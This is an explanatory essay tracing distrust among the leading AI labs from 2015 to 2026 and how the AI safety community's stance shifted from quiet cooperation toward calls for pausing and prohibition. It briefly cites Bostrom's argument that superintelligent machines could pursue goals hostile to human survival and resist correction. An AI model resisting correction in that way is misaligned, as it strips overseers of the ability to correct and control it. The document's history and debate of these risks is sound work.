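# Distrust between AI labs and its effect on cooperation over safety

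## How the leading AI labs came to distrust one another

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models. The best-known American ones in 2026 are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (Grok). They compete for customers, computing power and a fairly small pool of researchers. Several of their founders also believed from the start that the technology could do enormous harm in the wrong hands, which repeatedly led to new companies. People who distrusted Google started OpenAI in 2015, and about five years later people who had lost faith in OpenAI's leaders started Anthropic. Elon Musk, who had helped to start OpenAI, set up xAI in 2023 to compete with it.

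Safety work is research and precautions meant to prevent serious harm from AI. It includes training models to behave as their makers intend, testing them for dangerous abilities, and guarding them against theft and misuse. A lab can do much of this alone, but some of it requires rivals to cooperate. They can do joint research, such as testing each other's models, and accept common rules, whether in law or in voluntary standards. They can also keep to a common pace, so that no lab has to skip precautions to keep up. Some of these steps are much riskier than others. A lab that lets a competitor test its model risks embarrassment and perhaps the loss of a few secrets. A lab that slows down in reliance on a competitor's promise risks its place in the market, and its leaders may also fear letting a dangerous competitor get ahead.

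A lab may distrust a rival's aims, believing that the rival would use powerful AI badly if it got the technology first. It may also distrust the rival's conduct, believing that the rival will break its word or cut corners while the lab keeps its own commitments. Inspection can, at least in principle, ease distrust of conduct, because a lab that can check whether a competitor has stopped a training run does not need to take the competitor's word for it. Inspection does much less for someone who objects to the competitor winning at all, since the competitor could keep every promise and still end up with the power.

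Most of the early documents became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. Both sides had reasons for releasing the emails they did, but the emails predate the lawsuit, so they are better evidence of what people thought at the time than anything the same people have said since.

### Google as the first rival

In 2015, OpenAI's future founders were worried about DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis had co-founded and Google had bought the year before. On 25 May, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no. If not, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to the released correspondence quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Altman had in mind a sort of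 Manhattan Project, with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf.

A month later he proposed five people to govern it: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever that was unclear. Musk agreed to all of it. The people drafting this early plan wanted to address one company having too much power, and they do not seem to have found it odd to give control to five people instead.

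Neither man spelled out in these messages what Google would do wrong. Musk later told Tucker Carlson in an interview that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder and once Musk's close friend, was not taking AI safety seriously enough. Musk has also said that Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital minds. Musk was recalling a private quarrel years later, when he was competing with Google.

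Musk's emails of 2016 are more heated. In February he told Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His complaint was only about DeepMind's aims. He did not accuse it of breaking a promise, and he offered no evidence that it held this philosophy. A few days earlier he had guessed that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He concluded that OpenAI should hire better people, and faster.

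Hiring was already causing tension between the labs. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI was publicly announced, Altman wrote to Musk that he had "just got word" of a plan by DeepMind to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it". He added that DeepMind's people had been cornering recruits at the field's main conference, and he asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Altman was passing on a rumour, and the correspondence does not include DeepMind's side, but the rumour still led OpenAI to raise pay. Brockman later recorded that the founding staff got an extra $100,000 each, along with a request that they personally promise to ignore all counteroffers.

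Three weeks before the launch, Brockman had written that he hoped OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group", collaborate widely and turn the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. By February, about three months later, OpenAI had become a competitor. When Brockman asked how much to pay new recruits, Musk answered that they would either get the best people or get "whipped by Deepmind".

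### The fight over who would control OpenAI

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed. Everyone involved, including Musk, came to accept some kind of for-profit company, but they could not agree on who would run it.

OpenAI has published its version of events twice, both times as a defendant. In March, *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) said that Musk had wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, that he withheld funding during the talks, and that he then proposed merging the lab into Tesla. In December, OpenAI released more of the emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). That post's narrative says that Musk demanded "absolute control" and quotes him as saying he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company".

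Musk's sentence continued "but this will change quickly", and he went on to describe a board of twelve, later perhaps sixteen, on which he expected to have about 25% of the influence. OpenAI printed the full email further down, so it concealed nothing, but the excerpt in its own account omits the half that helps Musk. Other evidence counts against Musk. In messages between Brockman and Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's go-between with the lab, one of them described Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60% of the shares. Altman testified at the 2026 trial that Musk insisted on control and would not sign a contract limiting it, which had made Altman "extremely uncomfortable", according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Musk Wanted Control of OpenAI* (2026).

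On 20 September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They agreed with Musk that Hassabis might create "an AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the work people do), but they had the same worry about Musk. He had said that he did not want to control the final AGI, yet during the negotiation he had shown them how much absolute control mattered to him. They feared he would keep control when the time came "despite current intent to the contrary". Musk had told them that they were protected because they could leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI it would matter more than any individual in it, and their leaving would change nothing.

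The argument holds even if Musk sincerely promised in 2017 to give up control later. When the time came, he could still have had every reason to keep control, and nobody could have made him give it up. Sutskever and Brockman's remedy was a structure in which no one would ever be in that position.

They had doubts about Altman too. They wrote that they could not fully trust his judgments because they did not understand his "cost function", meaning what he was really trying to achieve. They said his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motive and how it connected to his political goals. They also blamed themselves for letting the prospect of financial return sway them and for not speaking up earlier.

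Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for other people's start-up. Taken at face value, this was a complaint about conduct, that he had given money to a charity and its staff were preparing to turn it into a business. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Two days later Zilis told Musk that Altman had also lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, and had found their messages inconsistent and at times childish. At the end of January 2018 Musk said OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and in February he left the board.

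### The Amodei group leaves

Dario Amodei, a biophysicist by training who had been doing AI research at Google, joined OpenAI in mid-2016. His sister Daniela followed. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal wrote the fullest account of why the siblings left, based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. The Greek newspaper To Vima republished it.

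Some of the disagreements they describe were about how to handle a dangerous technology. One evening in early 2016, before Amodei joined OpenAI, he and Brockman argued about whom to warn. Brockman thought AI developers should tell the whole American public what was coming, while Amodei thought it was better to tell the government first about sensitive matters, such as the speed of progress. Brockman concluded that Amodei did not want the public to know, and later saw the argument as an example of how OpenAI and Anthropic differ.

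A more serious clash in the autumn of 2017 gave Amodei a reason to distrust Brockman. An ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired presented OpenAI's leaders with an early proposal for cooperation between rival developers. OpenAI would coordinate among AI companies, and eventually between them and the US government, with the goal of an international regime for advanced AI. Brockman saw the plan as a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When asked which ones, he named the nuclear powers of the United Nations Security Council, reasoning that this would not upset the balance between them. Those powers included Russia and China. Amodei saw the idea as close to treason and considered quitting.

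Most of the other episodes concern power and credit. While Musk was still OpenAI's main funder, he asked for a list of every employee's contributions, and 10% to 20% of the roughly 60 staff lost their jobs. Amodei thought the way it was done was cruel. When Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman promised they wouldn't be. Amodei then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire him if they ever thought he was doing badly. Later, when research on large language models took off, Amodei and his sister fought to keep Brockman away from it. Amodei also resented being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama and felt that Altman played down his part in the lab's results.

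By 2020 the executives were openly accusing each other. Altman called the Amodeis into a room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied. He said another executive had told him this. Daniela Amodei brought her in, and she said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it. According to an older news report quoted in Willison (2023), the scientist who left to form Anthropic had gone to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out, and left only after that failed. If that is right, Altman's suspicion may have had some basis, though it is unclear from the report whether they went to the board before or after his accusation.

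At the end of the year, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. He also wrote a memo that divided AI companies into two types. "Market" companies, among which he counted OpenAI, believe they improve the world by building and selling products. "Public good" companies do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. His ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. Weeks later, he, Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues had left OpenAI.

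The Anthropic founders are usually said to have left OpenAI over safety. Hagey and Jin present the safety reasons as real but give more space to quarrels over who reported to whom. The two cannot be fully separated, because someone who believes that a lab's leader makes incompatible promises to his own executives has both a personal grievance and a reason to doubt that leader's promises about safety.

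### A merger that lasted a few days

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever had given the independent directors a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. One of those directors, Helen Toner, later testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's hurried launch from social media. She gave this as an example of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

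Within days, the directors had approached their rival Anthropic. Dastin and Dugar (2023) reported in *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger*, citing two people with knowledge of the talks, that the board had asked Amodei about replacing Altman and possibly combining the companies, and that he declined both. Sutskever gave a slightly different account under oath in October 2025, when Musk's lawyers questioned him in a deposition that Drew covered in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. He said that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement", but that practical obstacles then got in the way. The two accounts can both be true, since Anthropic may have been interested at first and declined later.

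Accounts conflict more sharply over who wanted the merger. Sutskever testified that other directors were much more supportive than he was, and that Toner was the one who suggested it. In a public reply quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, Toner denied arranging the call with Anthropic and disagreed that any director except Sutskever favoured the idea.

OpenAI's lawyer used the same deposition to bring out another set of connections. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Its former head, Holden Karnofsky, had once sat on OpenAI's board and is married to Daniela Amodei. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that Sutskever recalled as criticising OpenAI and praising Anthropic. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a sitting director. None of this proves that the directors acted on Anthropic's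 behalf, and Toner says they fired Altman because they could not rely on what he told them. But people at OpenAI who were inclined to suspect Anthropic's involvement could point to these connections.

Nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees threatened to quit, and Altman was back within a week. In March 2019 he had sent Musk a draft announcement in which OpenAI declared itself willing to merge with a "value-aligned organization", even at the cost of its investors' returns, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise. In 2023 a merger with the most obvious candidate became a possibility for a few days, but only once trust inside OpenAI had collapsed.

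### Musk returns as a competitor and a plaintiff

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019, with the nonprofit in control and a limit on what investors could earn. Musk saw the announcement in advance and asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest. In October 2022, after reading that the company was worth about $20 billion, he texted Altman that this was "a bait and switch". Altman agreed that it "feels bad", said he had seen no other way to raise the capital, and offered Musk the equity he had earlier declined. Musk started xAI in March 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024.

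Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had "stole[n] a charity" by moving the staff and intellectual property of a nonprofit to which he had given $38 million into a company that enriched insiders. He asked the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit, and the defendants could have had to return up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the money came with no conditions, that Musk himself had supported a for-profit as long as he would control it, and that he was suing to hurt a competitor. John Ruwitch reports both sides in Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Against the charge that it had abandoned openness, OpenAI could point to a January 2016 email exchange in which Musk replied "Yup" after Sutskever told him that it would make sense to be "less open" as AGI came closer and that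 it was fine not to share the science.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The limit was three years, as Fortune (2026) noted, and the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. They also did not rule on OpenAI's counter-charge that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, in a post that Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes.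 He is right that the verdict does not clear OpenAI on the merits, but it does not support his account either. The most thoroughly documented accusation of a broken promise in the industry therefore remains undecided.

### The feud in public

Until 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had mostly kept their mutual dislike private. In February Anthropic ran a Super Bowl advertising campaign that mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in its chatbot, without naming the company. Altman called one of Anthropic's campaigns "clearly dishonest" and accused the company of "doublespeak". At an AI summit in New Delhi that month, Prime Minister Narendra Modi closed a session by having the technology leaders join hands and raise them, but Altman and Amodei touched elbows instead.

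Anthropic had been arguing with the US Department of War over limits on the military use of Claude because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. When the two sides failed to agree, Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Meanwhile, OpenAI announced its own deal to do classified work. Anthropic later sued the administration over its exclusion from the department's business.

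Amodei's memo to staff on Anthropic's internal Slack leaked within a week. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, quotes him calling OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater", and many of Altman's statements "straight up lies". In another passage, which Hagey and Jin quote in To Vima, he wrote that the facts fitted "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". He was therefore interpreting a defence contract in light of the events of 2018 to 2020. The memo is good evidence of what Amodei believes but weaker evidence about OpenAI's contract, because he led the company that had just lost out and was writing to employees whose morale he had an interest in keeping up.

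He had been saying similar things for months. He compared the court battle between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin when talking to colleagues, and called Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump political committee "evil". He likened OpenAI and other competitors to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. Hagey and Jin report that inside Anthropic this is a brand strategy, which presents the company as the "healthy alternative". He could sincerely believe what he says and also use it for marketing, but that phrase makes Altman's charge of dishonesty easier to understand.

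Goldman asked how much cooperation on safety anyone could expect from two men who plainly could not get along. The question is fair, but her article also contains some grounds for hope. The two companies had at times tested each other's models for safety, and both had signed voluntary commitments. Public endorsements of pacing, the deliberate slowing of gains in capability, followed in September 2026.

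### What the labs hold against one another

The oldest complaint is about concentration of power. Altman and Musk made it against Google, Sutskever and Brockman made it against Musk, and outsiders make it against the whole industry. Goldman recalls that in 2023 the researcher Yoshua Bengio called control of AI by a few companies the "number two problem", after the threat to human existence. The complaint is mostly about aims, and it is hard to answer because good behaviour now proves little about what someone would do with a power that nobody has yet had. By 2025 Sutskever had a rather bleak view of this. He told the lawyers that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be someone skilled in the ways of power, and that the choice will resemble one between politicians. He thought it very hard, though not impossible, for a saint to end up in charge.

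Accusations of broken promises concern conduct, so documents and witnesses can in principle help settle them. Altman is accused of giving his executives incompatible assurances, and OpenAI of turning from a charity into a business. The board also complained that it had not been kept informed. Anthropic is open to the same charge because it revised its safety framework so that it would no longer hold back a new model unilaterally just because it did not yet know how to make the model safe. But few of these claims have been properly examined. The court ruled on the time limit and did not reach the merits. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and he admitted under oath that he had not checked several of her claims with the people they concerned. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

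Commercial motives give AI labs reason to suspect their rivals, and equal reason to discount the suspicions their rivals voice. In early March 2026, OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $25 billion and Anthropic more than $19 billion, according to figures that Goldman cites. A year earlier, OpenAI's had been roughly three times Anthropic's. Both companies were heading for the stock market. When the gap closes that fast, calling a rival unsafe is also a sales pitch, and the rival can avoid answering by saying the accusation is only meant to win customers. Musk met the same difficulty in court, where OpenAI could point to xAI and present every complaint of his as a competitor's.

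The last source of distrust is poaching and leaks. This worry goes back to the DeepMind counteroffers of 2015. xAI later sued OpenAI, accusing it of obtaining xAI's trade secrets through an engineer, Xuechen Li. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to steal anything, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI appealed the next month, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

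An idea shared in conversation or during a joint project is harder to trace than files taken by a departing engineer, which a court can at least ask about. The records that would show whether a rival had used the idea belong to the rival, so a researcher deciding how much to disclose to another lab would have to rely on that lab's word about whether it had used the idea.

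## How the AI safety community's attitude to the labs and their rivalry changed

Like lab executives, the AI safety community had to decide how far to trust a lab. The community consists of the researchers, funders, forum writers and campaigners, inside and outside the labs, who work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Many of the labs' safety staff came from it. For most of the 2010s its members thought it unwise, and a little rude, to oppose a lab openly. By 2026 some of them wanted governments to prohibit what the labs were trying to build, and more than a thousand lab employees had asked for the means to slow it down.

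### Before 2014: a worry with no standing

The worry is older than any of the labs. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines. The first such machine would be the last invention anyone needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace how this idea reached the universities and find little but speculation before 2000. Even Martin Rees, an astronomer who later co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, placed the people who expected runaway machine intelligence "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe".

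Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the first organisation devoted to AI safety, the Singularity Institute, in 2000. It planned to build a safe advanced AI itself and did not try to restrain others. It later turned to studying the dangers, and in 2012 it took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Some of the people most afraid of AI therefore started out believing that the right people should build it first, and OpenAI's founders reached the same conclusion in 2015.

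Academic researchers mostly ignored all this. In *Diary of a Doomer*, David Krueger (2026) recalls starting a master's degree in 2013 at the University of Montreal, then one of the best places in the world for deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. He expected that the experts would have good reasons not to worry about extinction, or would be looking forward to machines replacing humanity, or would not have thought about it. Mostly they had not. Over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI arrived. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and the others looked at him as if he were crazy. At this stage there were no norms for dealing with the labs, because it was embarrassing even to raise the subject.

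### From 2014 to 2018: respectability, with the labs in the room

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that machines far cleverer than people could pursue goals incompatible with human survival and resist correction. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book. A few months earlier, Stephen Hawking had signed a similar warning with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Krueger remembers that almost all AI researchers were annoyed, and thinks they engaged with the argument only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public.

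Krueger's supervisor, Yoshua Bengio, put the alarm about AI risk down to people reading too much science fiction. He sent the research group an article criticising an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Krueger objected, and the email thread ran to 66 replies, 21 of them his and 11 Bengio's. Bengio soon came to think that the concern was valid and a few people should work on it, but that other problems were more pressing. In his memoir, Krueger tells the story as someone whom events have proved right, and he is not generous to the other side's arguments. But he also reproduces his own email from the time, which is milder than the memoir.

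Part of the change was probably in what people were willing to say publicly. Russell, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, reported that senior people who had never expressed concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". Conferences helped them say so openly. FLI brought researchers together in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in California in January 2017. CSER (2017), the Cambridge centre Rees had co-founded, called the second meeting a sequel to the first. The Asilomar programme mixed superintelligence with less awkward topics such as autonomous weapons and biased algorithms, so researchers could attend without seeming to endorse anything strange.

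The organisers of the Asilomar meeting wanted the labs there. MIRI's director sat on a panel with people from DeepMind and OpenAI, and the MIRI *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) noted that the principles adopted at the meeting included cautions about arms races. One principle called on teams developing AI to cooperate actively to avoid cutting corners on safety. Leaders of AI labs agreed to the principles, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a reference page on such statements. They gave up nothing by agreeing, since the principles included no way to check whether anyone kept to them. Eleven months before the meeting, Musk, who spoke there, had privately told OpenAI that it must hire faster or DeepMind would beat it.

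A few people outside the labs had already objected to the race. The best-known objection is *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Slate Star Codex, within days of OpenAI's launch. Musk and Altman had told an interviewer that they wanted powerful AI to be available to everyone, so that no single company could dominate. When the interviewer asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil", Altman answered that many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor.

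Alexander thought they were worrying about the wrong kind of developer. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins if the two are otherwise evenly matched. The hope had been that the best researchers would all understand the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

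Alexander's argument explicitly assumes that AI might go from roughly animal to superhuman ability very quickly, leaving no time for many people's AIs to balance one another, and that a powerful AI is hard to control. He conceded that OpenAI's plan makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy. He also ranked the dangers differently from OpenAI's founders. They most wanted to prevent Google from taking over the world, which he considered far less serious than human extinction. Someone who ranks the dangers that way has much less reason to start a second lab out of distrust of the first.

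Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI was responding to the essay in January 2016 when he wrote the email to Musk about becoming "less open" as AGI came closer. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, another early essay, criticized the rivalry more directly, arguing that however dangerous DeepMind was alone, a credible competitor close behind made it more dangerous.

Alexander's restraint illustrates how critics treated the labs at the time. After talking to people in the field, he had the impression that competition was heating up, and he called OpenAI "an act of desperation". Yet he neither urged anyone to refuse to work there nor asked a government to intervene. He said he would not question the decisions of people smarter and better informed than himself, and hoped they knew something he did not.

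### From 2019 to 2022: friends of the labs

By the end of the decade, people who worried about AI could earn a good salary working on the problem, and the labs were the obvious employers. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic on its board of jobs picked for tackling the world's most pressing problems. Some were in engineering or technical support and had little to do with safety. When a critic complained, the charity removed one software job and kept most of the others.

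There was a serious case for joining a lab. Unlike an outsider, an employee can see what the lab is doing, talk about safety over lunch with the people building the models, and blow the whistle if the lab behaves recklessly. Critics replied that a safety job might be largely ceremonial, and asked when, if ever, the people in these jobs would resist their employer.

In August 2022 Alexander described the resulting social world in an essay released as an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022). He asked his audience to imagine oil companies and environmentalists as two wings of one "fossil fuel community", with Exxon working on "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace working on "fossil fuel safety", and everyone going to the same parties. He wrote that AI really was like that. Two of the biggest safety teams belonged to DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers. He then asked whether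 safety people should be more hostile to the companies, for example by being cooler towards friends who took jobs building more capable AI, or by agitating for regulation.

He saw three main reasons against it, which Grace (2022) summarised that December in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. The first was that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, and leave the field to the reckless ones. The second was that coordinating with the whole world, including large and frightening countries, looked close to impossible. The third was that agitating for slower progress would mean "defecting" against lab researchers, who were good friends of the safety community and whose goodwill kept safety on the labs' agenda. The first reason shows how distrust between labs could also protect them from outside criticism, because critics had a motive to keep quiet about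 a lab as long as it could point to a worse one.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, disputed all three. She described something close to a taboo on trying to persuade people not to build dangerous AI. She saw a double standard in people who proposed to build a perfectly benevolent superintelligence but thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, including nuclear power, human cloning and many kinds of medical research, usually without a world government.

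Her answer on friendship was that pressing for caution also served AI researchers' interests, since many of them thought the technology might kill everyone. If the labs would retaliate against critics, she wrote, people should describe the concern honestly as "we might get punished" instead of "we shouldn't defect". The word "defect" made the safety side sound treacherous for pursuing its own goals, while the labs could go on building and still count as cooperating.

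She also argued against the idea that everyone was trapped in an arms race. An ordinary arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. In her version, building uses one unit and a lone builder takes the other side's ten. She then added a 50% chance that both sides lose everything if anyone builds. If the other side holds back, a side now loses 1 on average by building and nothing by holding back too. If the other side builds, it loses 6 on average by building and 10 by holding back. Each side therefore wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which both sides prefer restraint if they are confident enough that the other will show it too.

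Grace admitted that she had made up the numbers, and the result is quite sensitive to them. With the stakes she chose, building alone stops being worthwhile only once the chance of disaster passes 45%. She cited a survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5% to 10%, and at that level her toy game is still an ordinary arms race. That changes only if extinction is counted as far worse than losing to a rival. Most people would count it that way, but someone who deeply distrusts a rival's aims might not. Grace thought slowing down was probably a good idea, and she mainly wanted people to stop dismissing it without thought.

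Slowing AI development became a much more common goal in the AI safety community at about this time. The essay can't explain all of this change, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before the essay came out.

### 2023 and 2024: two letters and a loss of faith

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). The labs carried on. Musk signed the letter and started xAI in the same month. He may well have believed in the pause, but he was asking competitors to stop while he entered the market, and people who already distrusted him could see his signature as self-serving.

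The second letter, in May, was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger had first proposed it. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who headed the three leading labs, all signed, and so did Bengio, who nine years earlier had blamed science fiction for such fears. They could all agree to it partly because it contained no demands. None of the three lab heads had signed the pause letter, which called on the labs to do something specific.

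Still, a lab head who had signed the extinction statement could no longer dismiss a critic's fear as fantasy, and critics could ask why he was building the technology anyway. Some also asked this of Anthropic, the lab with the best reputation for safety. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation ran a shared workspace for safety researchers in Berkeley, said he closed the office partly because he distrusted Anthropic's strategy. As he saw it, the plan was to gain influence by building powerful models and then be more careful than everyone else. It relied on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he thought he was barely better at judging their character than he had been with the leaders of FTX, the fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange. He also thought his own community had helped create all three leading labs, and he would have felt better about a world without them.

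OpenAI's board crisis in November 2023 weakened the case for trying to influence the labs quietly from inside. Many people had been reassured that a nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, until Altman quickly returned. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent systems, both left. Leike complained publicly that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety, and went to work for Anthropic. In June a small group of current and former employees, mostly from OpenAI, published a letter asking for the right to warn the public without retaliation. The presence of such insiders was supposed to make the labs safer, and some of them were now saying publicly that it had not.

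Public interest faded anyway. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy observed in March 2026 that people had begun using AI for work and children's birthday parties, and had stopped talking about the end of the world.

### 2025 and 2026: prohibition, petition and resignation

Campaigners became more demanding during this quieter period. In October 2025 FLI called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians and public figures from the left and the right. The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, but the new one set no end date and put the burden of proof on the labs.

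At first, lab employees protested individually. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 and warned in a letter that the "world is in peril" from several crises at once. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* described his departure as the latest in a wave. Employees of rival companies also began to act together. When Anthropic sued the US government over its exclusion from Pentagon business, OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting it.

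A much larger joint action came on 28 July, when staff from several labs published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers said that competitive pressure kept any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the statement's website later listed 1,324.

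TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces an early count by company. The count is rough because it used LinkedIn for the total number of staff.

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

A substantial number of Meta employees signed too, while SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing.

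Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the statement, and their companies endorsed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The statement is therefore weaker evidence of staff independence than Nolan's (2026) headline, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, might suggest. It may be stronger evidence about the labs, because companies whose leaders openly despised one another had agreed on the same text.

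The statement attracted important signatures partly because it was vague. TheZvi, who admired it, thought it went about as far as it could without losing them, and called some of its ambiguity deliberate. Nate Soares of MIRI was more critical. He said that experts disagreed over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation was between 2% and 20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, somebody would close it at once. He called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it still understated the danger.

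On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He said OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understood the risks well but were locked in the race (Fortune, 2026).

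That is an uncomfortable judgement for Anthropic. Its founders had left OpenAI because they did not trust the people in charge, and Coxon, who had worked at both companies, was saying that better understanding had not led to better conduct. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he considered the safety work real but inadequate to the pressure on it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly agreed with much of this. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed the company was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

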